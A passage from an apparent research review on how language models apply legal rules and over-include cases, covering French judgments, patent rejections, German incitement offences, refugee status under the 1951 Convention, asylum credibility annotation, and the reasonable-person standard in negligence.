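All four models showed a substantial effect of purpose, whereas a model that read rules only literally would show none. Both people and models gave the text less weight in the new vignettes, which the researchers had not expected. They take this as a sign that the models pick up subtle differences in meaning and do not just repeat memorized answers. But the shift was tiny among people and looks larger among models, so memorized answers could still have made the models somewhat more literal on the published cases.

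Four newer and smaller models also responded to both text and purpose, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the scale. The models' average ratings correlated strongly with people's, with a median correlation of 0.91.

A model can rank cases as people do and still find more violations, so a strong correlation does not guarantee similar verdicts. In an experiment with yes-or-no answers, researchers instructed models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for fifteen. Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only the text, and in 18% to 24% of those that went against only the purpose. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%. In this design, the gap between the two kinds of case equals the effect of text minus the effect of purpose, so one can calculate it for people too. The gap was about 9 percentage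 points for people who had to answer quickly, about 42 for people who had to wait, at least 71 for Claude, and at most 21 for Gemini. Of these two models, both from 2024, only Claude was much more literal than people.

Nunes and colleagues tested five more recent models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found little difference. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change, though with about 60 runs per level, the experiment could have missed small changes. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, where 1 would mean that the text decided every case. GPT-OSS 120B found more violations at low effort than at medium or high.

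The experiments are good evidence against the claim that models only match words. They are weaker evidence of how models handle legal work, because the researchers stated each rule's purpose outright, left no fact in doubt, and compared the models with lay people.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested whether people and models would depart from a stated policy, for example when a price was one cent over the limit. The models overwhelmingly refused, while people were more flexible, especially about small excesses. A price one cent over the limit breaks the policy on any reading, so the only question was whether to overlook the breach. A model can consider a rule's purpose when deciding what the rule covers and still refuse to make exceptions to it.

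### Statutory language in judgments and patent files

Statutory language appears in legal documents for many reasons besides a court applying the statute. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, tested whether models can identify when a short passage from a French judgment applies a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legal experts labeled 1,015 pairs of passage and article, and a third settled the 339 on which they disagreed.

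In 66 pairs, the best system, which combined four trained models, wrongly reported that the court had applied the statute. In 37 of these, the statutory language was present but the court had not applied it. In one passage, the court was interpreting a commercial lease that had copied the Code's wording on major repairs to main walls, vaults, beams and roofs. In another, the court was reporting one party's argument about when a waiver counts. In 28 of the other 29 errors, the system had the right area of law but the wrong rule.

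The experts had disagreed on 45 of the 66 pairs, so many of these errors were not clear mistakes. The system was too strict overall, missing 172 real applications, far more than it wrongly identified. The 37 errors therefore illustrate over-inclusion but don't show that it is the usual kind of error.

Prompted chat models tended to make the opposite error, saying yes too often. Floro and colleagues asked ten of them whether each passage applied the article, without training them on the task. The experts had accepted 44% of the pairs. Nine of the ten models accepted a larger share, and six accepted at least 84%. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI's o3 model had preselected the pairs, keeping only those it judged to be applications, so the set contains many passages that a model could easily mistake for one. But o3 also said yes too often. The researchers had told it to answer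 no whenever it was in doubt, and the experts still rejected 56% of the pairs it had accepted. A check of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected found no missed applications.

In patent law, an examiner may reject an application because the invention would have been obvious given what was already known, or because a claim does not make clear what it covers (indefiniteness). *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write examiners' decisions for 480 US patents and compared the models' objections with the examiners' own. On obviousness, the models missed only 7.6% of the examiners' objections but had a fabrication rate of 47.6%, where a fabrication is an objection the examiner had not made. On indefiniteness, they missed 19.9% and had a fabrication rate of 60.0%. The models also rejected applications that the examiner had allowed, citing conflicts with earlier inventions that did not exist.

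The models both invented and missed many objections on novelty and patent eligibility, which looks more like confusion than a tendency to err in one direction. Some of the "fabrications" may be defensible, since an examiner may not raise every valid objection. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5-mini, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Access to the documents the examiner had considered raised every model's share of correct legal grounds but did not reliably improve the final decision. The role a model is assigned may matter more than the evidence it sees. The same models scored much higher, as judged by another model, when they answered an examiner's objections on behalf of the applicant. A model acting as examiner has to find the faults itself, and the role may make it more likely to find some.

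### Offences found too readily

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred and calls for violence, but only if the target is a protected group and the statement is suited to disturbing the public peace. One social media post called for wiping out "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans. The post calls for violence, and ethnic Germans are a protected group. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) concludes that the post is still not punishable under this provision, because the public peace element requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which a majority does not face. A reader who judges the post as a whole will easily miss this.

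The study tested six models on 868 posts, roughly one in eleven of them punishable according to lay annotators. With only a short instruction, the models flagged 89% to 100% of the punishable posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were punishable. Because so few posts were punishable, these figures imply that the models wrongly flagged only something like 15% to 25% of the lawful posts. A long prompt that defined every element and explained how the elements combine made no consistent difference.

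Von Cossel's explanation is that models confuse what is offensive with what is illegal. For instance, most prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, although a different subsection covers it. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which deals with German defamation offences, reports more promising results with prompts and finds that concrete legal knowledge did help.

The study recommends having a model answer yes or no on each element separately and a program combine the answers in a fixed logic tree. For five of the six models, 73% to 86% of the posts they flagged with this method were punishable, and three of the six still caught 82% to 89% of the offences. On 102 posts labeled by a legal expert, GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 22 with the long prompt to 5 with this method, though that sample contained only nine offences. The author is affiliated with the Rulemapping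 Group, which shares its name with the method, so independent replication would be valuable.

Early chat models already accepted many charges that did not apply. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), ChatGPT answered yes or no to each of several candidate charges. It said yes to 94% of the correct charges, but only 27% of its yes answers were correct.

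Acquittals are a harder test. *Beyond Guilt* (2024) introduced the first benchmark for predicting judgments that includes them, but its innocent cases came from rewriting by a language model. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) collected real acquittals from South Korean courts. Given step-by-step instructions, GPT-4.1 mini found the defendant guilty in 59.7% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 76.8%. Jeong and Lee attribute this to the descriptions of the facts, which follow the prosecution's account. If they are right, part of the problem is not over-inclusion, because a model that takes allegations as proved may understand the offence but be wrong about what happened.

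In the same study, a small model judging Chinese cases became more likely to convict, and somewhat better at telling the guilty from the innocent, when it first listed the elements of the offence (offender, victim, act and state of mind). Without this step, it convicted 29.6% of both groups, so its verdicts had no relation to guilt. Adding the step raised the conviction rate to 56.1% for the innocent and 78% for the guilty.

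Jeong and Lee then had models argue as defense lawyers at each stage and reconsider the verdict. On the Korean cases, this cut Qwen 2.5's false conviction rate from 84% to 17% but raised the share of guilty defendants it acquitted from 10% to 31%. The method barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's false conviction rate and raised Llama 3.1's from 37% to 46%. Where the method works, it does so partly by raising the threshold for conviction. The right threshold depends on the area of law, because applying a test too broadly convicts an innocent person in a criminal case but protects someone who does not qualify in an asylum case.

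### How a test's structure multiplies small errors

A patent application can fail on any one of several grounds, and Wang and colleagues count five kinds of rejection. Suppose that an application has none of the five defects and that a model wrongly finds each of them 10% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that an error on one ground makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one false finding is then

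1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Since one finding is enough to reject the application, an error rate of 10% on each ground becomes 41% for the outcome.

Required elements have the opposite effect. If a model correctly finds each of burglary's five elements 95% of the time, again with independent errors, it finds all five in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of real burglaries and misses the other 23%.

However, requiring every element also protects against over-inclusion. Suppose a test has five elements, and the model correctly finds an element that is present 95% of the time and wrongly finds a missing one 10% of the time. If one element is missing, the chance that the model convicts is 0.1 × 0.95⁴, or about 8%. If two are missing, the chance is 0.1² × 0.95³, or less than 1%.

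Independence is a strong assumption, because one model's errors on one case often have a common cause. A model that reacts to how offensive a post is may find every element present for that reason alone. If errors always occurred together, the five alternative grounds would produce a false rejection only 10% of the time, and the model would find all five elements of a real burglary 95% of the time. But much of the protection against over-inclusion would be lost, and with two elements missing, the chance of a false conviction could be close to 10%.

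This may be why separate questions helped so much with the German posts. They make it harder for one overall impression to determine the answer on every element. But requiring every element also led to missed posts. With the logic tree, GPT-5 mini caught only 14% of the punishable posts. If the tree had just three required elements and the errors were independent, a model that found each element 52% of the time would also catch about 14% (0.52³ ≈ 0.14).

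### Why the findings differ

Models took account of purpose in the vignettes but gave too many yes answers in much of the legal material. Word overlap explains part of this. In the French study, a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words performed nearly as well as the best single model. The combined system also missed a passage in which the court distinguished receiving a request from accepting it, perhaps because the passage did not echo the wording of the article on acceptance. But the German posts do not quote the Criminal Code, so shared wording can't be why models flagged them. Overlap also doesn't explain why the French system's false positives fell more often on passages that divided the experts, since that pattern remained after Floro and colleagues controlled for overlap.

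A second explanation is that the text given to the model leaves out an exception. Most people know about guide dogs, but far fewer know which French rules of proof apply to a consumer loan. In one of the French passages, a judge called a copy of a loan offer only a "beginning of proof in writing", an expression from the Civil Code. The system reported that the judge had applied the Code's article. According to the expert who settled the label, a special regime for consumer credit displaces that article. The article doesn't indicate this, so a model that receives only the article and the passage can take the exception into account only if it learned about the regime in training.

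Unlike the other material, the vignettes contain everything the reader needs, including the purpose of the rule. Their length matters less, since the German posts are also short and the French passages average 50 words. The French experts could open the whole judgment to see who was speaking, while the models had only the passage. For patents and criminal cases, the model also has to work out which parts of a long or one-sided account to rely on.

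Finally, in many of the prompts, the model only had to decide whether one article applied or one charge was made out. That kind of question draws attention to whatever supports a yes. The logic tree also consists of yes-or-no questions, but it reduced false alarms because it includes a question for every required element, and a no to any of them defeats the charge. Separate questions may also make models rely more on the text, if models resemble the people in Struchiner's experiments, who did so when they reasoned analytically. A model following a tree with no question about purpose or exceptions would find the blind man in breach every time, because he is in the restaurant with a dog.

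## Refugee status as a test case

Asking a separate question about each element helps only if the questions capture what the elements mean. Most of the words in the definition of a refugee look familiar, but lawyers use several of them more narrowly or broadly than other people do. Newspapers use "refugee" for people who have fled a war or a flood, but many of those people do not qualify under the 1951 Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees.

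Article 1A(2) of the 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as a person who is outside their country "owing to well-founded fear of being persecuted" for one of five reasons, and who cannot or, because of that fear, will not rely on that country's protection. The definition was originally limited to events before 1951, but a 1967 protocol removed that limit. National authorities and courts apply the definition. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, publishes a Handbook for the officials who decide claims. It is not binding, but courts often consult it.

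### The five elements

The applicant must be outside the country of nationality or, if stateless, outside the country of former residence. Someone who escapes to a safer town in the same country is not a refugee, however serious the danger. But the applicant need not have left out of fear. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, gives the example of a Nigerian who went to Canada to study engineering and whose family later learns that he is gay and threatens him. He can become a refugee without leaving Canada.

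UNHCR divides "well-founded fear" into a state of mind and an objective basis for it. The objective part does not require that harm be more likely than not. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a person with a 10% risk of persecution can have a well-founded fear. A program that predicts the most likely outcome for each applicant can therefore go wrong. If ten applicants each run a 15% risk, it would predict no harm to any of them, though one or two will probably be harmed and all ten may have a well-founded fear. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) argues that current models handle such low thresholds poorly in individual cases, though it reports no experiment.

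Documents are scarce in refugee cases, so the facts often come from the applicant's testimony. Officials have to decide whether they believe that testimony (credibility) and, separately, what would happen if the applicant went back (risk). They can believe all of the testimony and still find the risk too small for refugee status.

UNHCR says in the Handbook that persecution has no universally accepted definition. A threat to life or freedom for one of the five reasons is always persecution, and so are other serious violations of human rights. Discrimination usually isn't persecution, but several discriminatory measures together can be. An official may therefore have to weigh factors to decide whether there is persecution, even though persecution appears in a list of required elements.

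The persecution must also have a link to race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. This link depends on the persecutor's reason, so a man whom the police wrongly take for a dissident can qualify without holding any political opinion.

Finally, the applicant must be unable to rely on the home country's protection, or unwilling to because of the fear of persecution. UNHCR treats harm by neighbors or relatives as persecution when the authorities knowingly tolerate it or cannot offer effective protection. A law against domestic violence isn't enough to show effective protection if the police ignore it. Officials also commonly ask whether the applicant could live safely in another part of the country and could reasonably be expected to move there.

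These elements depend on one another more than the elements of burglary do. The fear must be of persecution, the persecution must be for one of the five reasons, and the missing protection must be protection against that persecution. Suppose a member of a religious minority flees a violent creditor, whom the police would arrest if she asked. She is abroad, she is afraid for good reason, she belongs to a persecuted minority, and the police do not protect that minority from mobs. A program that asked five loosely worded questions could get five yeses, although nobody threatens her because of her religion. Each question therefore has to incorporate the answer to the previous one.

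### Claims that meet every element and still fail

A person can satisfy all of Article 1A(2) and still not be a refugee. Article 1F excludes anyone if there are "serious reasons for considering" that they committed a war crime, a crime against peace, a crime against humanity, a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge before being admitted there, or acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations. For example, a militia commander whose government would torture him for his religion has a strong claim under Article 1A(2). If there are serious reasons to think he ordered a massacre, the Refugee Convention does not protect him, though the ban on returning people to torture may still prevent his removal. Articles 1D and 1E exclude some other people, such as those who already have the rights of nationals in the country where they live.

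If E₁ to E₅ stand for the elements and X for any ground of exclusion, the test has the form

refugee = E₁ and E₂ and E₃ and E₄ and E₅ and not X.

A model that receives only Article 1A(2) will make an over-inclusion error in the commander's case, much as the French classifier did when it lacked the special rules on consumer credit. A model that also receives Article 1F may exclude people too readily, because "serious reasons for considering" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and models have found offences too readily even under the criminal standard. A model could therefore wrongly find the five elements met and then wrongly apply the exclusion, and the two errors could cancel out in the final answer.

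### Displacement by climate change

Ioane Teitiota came to New Zealand from Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands. He claimed refugee status, arguing that rising seas were making his home uninhabitable. In 2013 the Immigration and Protection Tribunal accepted his account of spoiled wells, damaged crops and an overcrowded main island where people fought over land, but it refused his claim. The Supreme Court of New Zealand left the refusal in place in 2015.

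Much of the refugee definition, read literally, fits Teitiota, who was outside Kiribati, was afraid, and had evidence for his fear. A loose reader would wrongly treat the word "persecuted" as covering his case too. The tribunal held that persecution requires human agency, and nobody was inflicting the harm he feared. There was also no link to a Convention reason, since the sea threatened everyone on the islands alike. The Supreme Court added that he did not face serious harm on return and that there was no evidence that Kiribati was failing to do what it could for its people.

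A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake and refuse a good claim. The tribunal did not rule out that environmental damage could lead to refugee status, and it noted that aid after a disaster may become political. If a government sent drinking water to every village except those of one ethnic minority, a villager from that minority could have a good claim. A model that relies on the slogan "climate migrants are not refugees" would wrongly refuse her.

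Teitiota also complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In a decision published in 2020, the Committee found that New Zealand had not violated his right to life by deporting him, but accepted that the effects of climate change could make such a deportation unlawful in future. The decision concerned a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though news reports often present it as a ruling on climate refugees. The Covenant has no list of five reasons, and a model that cites the decision as an interpretation of the refugee definition has applied the wrong law.

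### Threats from a gang

In *Matter of S-E-G-* (2008), the US Board of Immigration Appeals considered the case of two brothers and their sister from El Salvador. Members of the gang MS-13 had beaten the brothers for refusing to join. The siblings' lawyers argued that young Salvadorans who resist recruitment are a "particular social group". The Board rejected this argument, even though these young people are a social group in the everyday sense of the words. It found the description too vague to mark out a definite set of people and saw no evidence that Salvadoran society regarded them as a group.

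Reading "social group" literally can also lead to errors in either direction. For example, someone who takes "group" to mean an association whose members know one another would sometimes find this element unmet when it is met. UNHCR's 2002 guidelines don't require members to know one another, so women in a particular country can be a social group even though most of them have never met.

Lawyers also disagree about how the parts of this element combine. In *Matter of M-E-V-G-* (2014), the Board required a group to have clear boundaries, recognition as a distinct group by the surrounding society, and a characteristic that members cannot or should not have to change. Under UNHCR's guidelines, either a shared characteristic or society's perception is enough, as long as the members share more than the risk of persecution. In its 2010 guidance on gangs, UNHCR accepts that people who resist recruitment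 can form a social group, and that refusing a gang's demands may express a political opinion where the gang controls a district.

The reference answer for the brothers depends on which country's interpretation applies, so a prompt that describes the threats but not the country deciding the claim has no single correct answer. Even if that country recognizes the group, the claim can fail because of the reason for the threat. If a gang extorts every shop on a street because it wants money, a threatened shopkeeper does not qualify just because he belongs to a recognized group.

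### Flight from general violence in war

A family that leaves a city under bombardment has a well-founded fear of death, and most people would say that its country cannot protect it. Yet according to the Handbook, people who have to leave because of an armed conflict are not normally refugees under the Convention. A literal reading leaves out the link to one of the five reasons, which is missing here because a shell that could land on any house isn't aimed at anyone's religion or politics.

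The words "not normally" allow for exceptions. Armies and militias often attack a district because of who lives there, and the attack itself can then be persecution for reasons of ethnicity or presumed political loyalty. Courts and UNHCR have differed on how much more the applicant must show. In *Adan* (1998), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, refused a Somali man who had fled fighting between clans, because he could not show a risk beyond the ordinary risks of clan warfare. UNHCR rejects that requirement in its 2016 guidelines. It holds that the definition makes no distinction between war and peace, and that an applicant's risk need not exceed that of other people in the same conflict.

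A person refused refugee status on this element may still avoid deportation. European countries grant subsidiary protection to people who face serious harm, such as indiscriminate violence in a war, without requiring a link to the five reasons. A model's answer may therefore be wrong about refugee status but right that the person should be allowed to stay.

### Asking models to decide claims

In her doctoral thesis, *Scarce Data and Complex Texts* (Palmieri, 2026), Palmieri tested whether models could tell these forms of protection apart, as part of work at the University of Bologna on a chatbot for asylum seekers. She gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 8B short lists of facts about applicants in Italy and asked them to choose between refugee status, subsidiary protection, special protection and no protection. Special protection is an Italian status for people who do not qualify for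 the first two but whom Italy may not remove for other reasons. The prompts contained no legal text or guidance, and the models' answers were compared with an expert's decisions. The thesis prints seven cases, each consisting of thirteen yes-or-no answers.

| Main facts | Expert | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not Nigerian, trafficked, vulnerable | Special | Special | Special or subsidiary | Subsidiary |
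| Man, not Nigerian, threats and violence | None | Special | Special | Subsidiary |
| Gay woman, Nigerian, juju ritual, vulnerable | None | Refugee | Refugee | Subsidiary |
| Man, Nigerian, juju ritual | None | None | Special | Subsidiary |
| Gay woman, Nigerian, trafficked | None | Refugee | Special | Subsidiary |
| Man, Nigerian, threats and violence, poor | Special | Subsidiary | Special | Subsidiary |
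| Woman, not Nigerian, little education, vulnerable | None | Special | Special | Subsidiary |

The expert refused protection in five of the seven cases, so a program that always answered "no protection" would have agreed with the expert five times. The three models together refused protection once in 21 answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with the expert twice, Gemini once (or twice, if its hedged answer counts), and Llama never, because it answered "subsidiary protection" every time.

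Palmieri concludes that models without legal guidance fall back on general humanitarian reasoning. The wrong answers all sound plausible because someone who has suffered threats and violence seems to deserve some kind of help. In the same thesis, GPT-4o mini chose the wrong diagnosis in no more than 20 of 158 medical cases in English. Palmieri attributes the difference from the asylum results to medicine's shared guidelines. But the medical prompts also included a full clinical description, while the asylum prompts contained only thirteen bare answers, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the asylum errors came from the difficulty of the law or the lack of facts.

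Some of the reference answers are debatable. Two of the five refusals concern gay women from Nigeria, where, as Rehaag notes, same-sex intimacy is a crime. Both women may belong to a particular social group and have a possible persecutor, and nothing in their lists of facts shows that Nigeria would protect them. GPT-4o mini's answer, refugee status, may be closer to the Convention than the expert's refusal, though a real official would first have to believe the account and assess the risk.

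For three applicants, the printed list shows only that they do not come from Nigeria, so nobody can tell what would happen to them in their home countries. The models also had to decide whether protection should be granted, while the chatbot project was meant to tell migrants what protection they were likely to get. If the expert was in effect forecasting the outcome in a system that refuses most applicants, the models and the expert were answering different questions.

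Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and all three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. There appears to be no published test of this kind on current models. The experiment does suggest that the word "protection" and a list of misfortunes can make a model more likely to answer yes, as offensive posts did in the German experiment. A better test would state the country of origin and the country deciding the claim, supply the law, and score each element separately.

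Verfassungsblog argues that asylum decisions vary too much between decision-makers to serve as a "ground truth" for a model. Studies have linked outcomes to the judge's gender, experience and political affiliation. In the Canadian decisions that Rehaag collected, claimants who had applied within a year of arrival won 28% of their published appeals on the merits. Claimants choose which refusals to appeal, so this figure can't be applied to all refusals. But a benchmark built from first decisions would have counted as correct many refusals that an appeal tribunal later overturned.

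### Reading decisions already made

Researchers more often use models to find out what an official decided and why. A high score on this task shows that a model can read a decision, but doesn't establish that it could have made the decision itself.

In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) had models report whether the Danish Refugee Appeals Board had assessed an applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it believed the applicant. They tried 21 open models of up to 35 billion parameters with 30 prompts each, which combined six levels of background, from none to a detailed expert account, with five ways of posing the question. They then tested the five most promising models, each with its three best prompts, on 200 new decisions.

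The macro F1 scores ranged from 84.4% to 94.7%. A system's macro F1 score is higher when it finds all the decisions that belong under each label without adding others, and the three labels (positive, negative and absent) count equally. Guessing credibility from the outcome of the case scored only 53%. The Board upheld a refusal in 199 cases in the whole collection and had found the applicant credible in 27 of them, so a reader who assumes every refusal means disbelief will often be wrong.

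The Board does not always state its view of credibility explicitly. In one decision, it treated a girl as a Somali citizen and "had to conclude" that she had never been to Somalia, had no family there and did not speak the language. Two experts labeled this a positive credibility assessment because the Board had accepted what she told it, but they had only medium confidence that it was an assessment at all. The Board allowed her to stay because a single girl of 16 would risk inhuman or degrading treatment in Somalia, and this finding about risk appears right beside the facts it had accepted.

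Models confused other judgments with assessments of the applicant's credibility. In one of the hardest test cases, the Board had used the language of credibility to make a judgment about the future. In another, it had assessed the credibility of the applicant's relative. The experts had labeled the assessment "absent" in both cases, but at least 14 of the 15 combinations found one. When one of the experts saw the models' answers, she found them acceptable and reconsidered her own. The two experts' labels were unusually consistent, matching on 196 of the 200 test cases, but they could still be arguable.

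All 15 combinations of model and prompt were right on 144 of the 200 decisions, and a majority vote among them was right on 192. Of the majority vote's eight errors, the expert considered four acceptable, two understandable and two unacceptable. Each combination on its own made at least one unacceptable error. Among models that performed similarly, changing the prompt altered individual answers more than changing the model did, which is a reason not to rely on one model with one prompt. The researchers left out the large commercial models because the data they have in mind is too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the scores are not an upper limit on what models can do.

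Rehaag used a model on a much larger scale to study a change in Canadian law. Officials had long treated a delay in claiming protection as one factor in credibility and weighed it together with the claimant's explanation. Since March 2026, under a rule set by Parliament, people who claim more than a year after they first entered Canada lose access to the refugee tribunal and its appeals, whatever their explanation. To find out whom the rule affects, Rehaag had Qwen3.5, an open model, extract the timing, grounds and outcome from nearly 29,000 published decisions.

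He first compared Qwen3.5's answers on 600 decisions with those of Claude Fable 5, then the most capable public model. Excluding the decisions Claude had screened out as irrelevant, the two models agreed on the outcome in 554 of 555 cases, on the grounds in 96%, and on the timing in only 91%. Qwen3.5 found just 37 of the 46 late claims that Claude had found. Timing was harder than grounds because published decisions often omit or black out dates. Qwen3.5 was somewhat more likely than Claude to classify persecution as gender-based, for example when police had sexually assaulted a political prisoner.

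This comparison shows that a small model can stand in for a large one, but it is weak evidence that either is right. To check the model's labels, Rehaag read 125 decisions himself and found the labels defensible in all but two instances. He applied a lenient standard, accepting any reasonable label even where he would have chosen another, and he notes that he was the only reviewer and knew what results were expected. The results are still good evidence that the labels are accurate enough for his purpose, comparing large groups of claims. Gender or sexual orientation was at issue in 41.5% of late claims and 31.1% of timely ones, and a few wrong labels would not erase a gap of that size. However, a single wrong label could mislead a lawyer who relies on it for one client's case.

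A decision may also leave an element open. If a tribunal finds no link to any of the five reasons, it can refuse the claim without ruling on state protection, and a model that has to answer "met" or "not met" will invent a finding. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) shows how often elements can be left open in US appeals over employment visas. Across 12,375 decisions, the appeals office expressly declined to rule on 19.8% of the criteria, and the petitioner had abandoned another 3.4%. Separate extractions by a Claude model agreed on about 97% of the outcomes but on only 83% to 85% of the legal issues that a decision addressed. Recent decisions of this office also state the result in the opening paragraph, so a model that seems to predict the outcome may have read it there unless a researcher removed that paragraph.

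### Traits that should not matter

Testing a model for bias usually means changing one trait, such as a name or a religion, and seeing whether the answer changes. In refugee cases, some of these traits are relevant under the legal definition of a refugee. A Christian and a Muslim from the same town may face very different risks, so a model that treats them differently may be applying the definition correctly. A fair experiment must vary something that has no bearing on the claim, such as the applicant's education when the danger comes from his politics.

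The experiment closest to an asylum decision covers immigration in general. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose the better of two invented applicants, 10,000 times. The profiles varied in nine traits, including gender, country of origin, education, language and reason for applying. Some applicants were escaping persecution, but Mao and Zhao did not ask the models to apply the refugee definition or tell them which traits the law permits an officer to consider.

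GPT-4 was about 97.5 percentage points more likely to choose an applicant who had a contract with an American employer than one who planned to look for work. It was 15.6 points more likely to choose an applicant escaping persecution than one joining family. It also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the country without permission, while human participants in an earlier version of the experiment were only 28.7 points less likely to choose such applicants. Mao and Zhao also report stereotypes about nationality and a preference for privileged groups. Some of these preferences would be unremarkable in choosing workers, but in a refugee claim, a job offer does not bear on any of the five elements, and the Convention limits the penalties that states may impose on refugees for entering illegally. The study shows only that two models, now several generations old, had these preferences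 in the experiment, not that a model would apply them to a refugee claim.

Other experiments on general decisions found bias in a different direction. According to *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently favored people described as African-American, female or young when making decisions, but showed relatively little bias when summarizing texts about people. Instructions against bias helped much more with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) reports less nationality bias in English than in other languages, and in those other languages step-by-step reasoning often increased the bias. This could matter for asylum files in Danish or Italian, though neither study tested refugee law. Since the direction of the bias changes with the task and the model, these results are a poor basis for guessing which applicants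 a current model would favor.

A model that only summarizes a refugee claim, rather than deciding it, can still harm the applicant if it leaves out the one fact that links the threats to her religion. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a test for this, in which a model summarizes the same claim with only the claimant's religion changed. Its results table contains only what the caption calls "illustrative placeholders", so it provides no evidence yet. Even with real figures, the test would need claims in which religion makes no difference to the danger, because otherwise a good summary should change when the religion does.

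## Judging what a reasonable person would do

Refugee law divides its question into elements, but an accident case may depend entirely on the undefined word "reasonable". Someone who injures another person through negligence has to pay for the harm, and negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. American judges usually give jurors little more than that definition.

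Courts compare the defendant with a generic person, whatever the defendant's own abilities. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land and did little about repeated warnings that it could catch fire. The haystack caught fire, and the fire destroyed his neighbor's cottages. Menlove said he had done his best, but he lost because a person of ordinary prudence would have done better. Courts make a few exceptions, such as comparing a seven-year-old with other seven-year-olds and a doctor with other doctors. A model therefore needs facts such as the defendant's age and profession to apply the test correctly.

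### Rival accounts of the reasonable person

On one account, reasonable care is the care people usually take. This fits the many jury instructions that use the phrase "ordinary care", and jurors can draw on what they have seen other people do. But most people may be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner defended the lack of a reliable radio by pointing to common practice. Judge Learned Hand replied that courts decide what care the law requires, and that some precautions are necessary even if everyone neglects them.

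*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) describes a stricter version of this account, which looks to the most careful people in a community instead of the average ones. Suppose that a quarter of pedestrians would have noticed a banana peel on a crowded sidewalk. A pedestrian who slips on it has done no worse than average, but has been less careful than the most attentive quarter would have been.

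Other accounts start from what people ought to do, regardless of what they actually do. Some scholars derive this from respect for other people's freedom, and others from an ethic of care. The most influential version is economic and asks which precautions are worth their cost. Hand gave it a formula in a later case. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of preventing it, a person who omits the precaution is negligent if

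B < P × L.

In one of Jaeger's examples, a farm does not buy equipment to dry its hay, and this adds a 1% risk of a fire that would do $5,000,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000. The farm is negligent if the equipment costs $25,000 and not negligent if it costs $75,000, even if every other farm in the county has bought it. Critics object that American jury instructions almost never mention the formula, and even its supporters admit that a burn or a lost leg is hard to price.

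A third possibility is that "reasonable" mixes the usual with the good. Tobia, in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested this on 217 people. Each person estimated thirteen quantities that matter in law, but one group gave the average amount, another the ideal amount, a third the reasonable amount and a fourth the legally reasonable amount. These are some of the mean answers:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
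|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks to return a product bought online | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Weeks of delay on a building project | 13.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Weeks of waiting for a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.8% | 22.2% | 18.5% |

For eleven of the thirteen quantities, the legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal. People may start from the average and adjust it toward the ideal, or start from the ideal and make allowances for how people behave, and the results fit either explanation. The averages are what people believe them to be, which may be far from the true figures.

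### What moves lay jurors

Jaeger compared how custom and cost affect judgments of negligence. He had 99 people read a standard jury instruction and decide four cases, each about a company that had skipped a precaution. Each case stated that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have taken the precaution, and that it cost either half or one and a half times the harm it was expected to prevent. People found the company negligent in 77% of cases when the precaution was common and in 49% when it was rare. Jaeger also combined each verdict with the person's confidence in it into a score, with 21 meaning certain negligence. The score changed by 5.0 points with how common the precaution was and by 1.1 points with its cost, and the effect of cost was not statistically significant.

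In a second experiment, with 111 people, he made the difference in cost much larger. The precaution cost either one-ninth of the expected harm or nine times the expected harm. Cost still had no detectable effect, but custom did.

Many people were stricter than any of the theories. In the first experiment, 42 of the 99 found the company negligent even when the precaution was rare and too expensive to be worth taking. In a third experiment, which left out cost, 29 of 60 found the company negligent even when no company would have taken the precaution. Jaeger suggests that some of these people may have been applying something close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even when they are not at fault.

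These habits only partly conflict with the textbooks. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, treats custom as evidence of reasonable care, though never as conclusive evidence. But its primary factors are the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the burden of precautions, and Jaeger's jurors seem to have ignored the burden of precautions.

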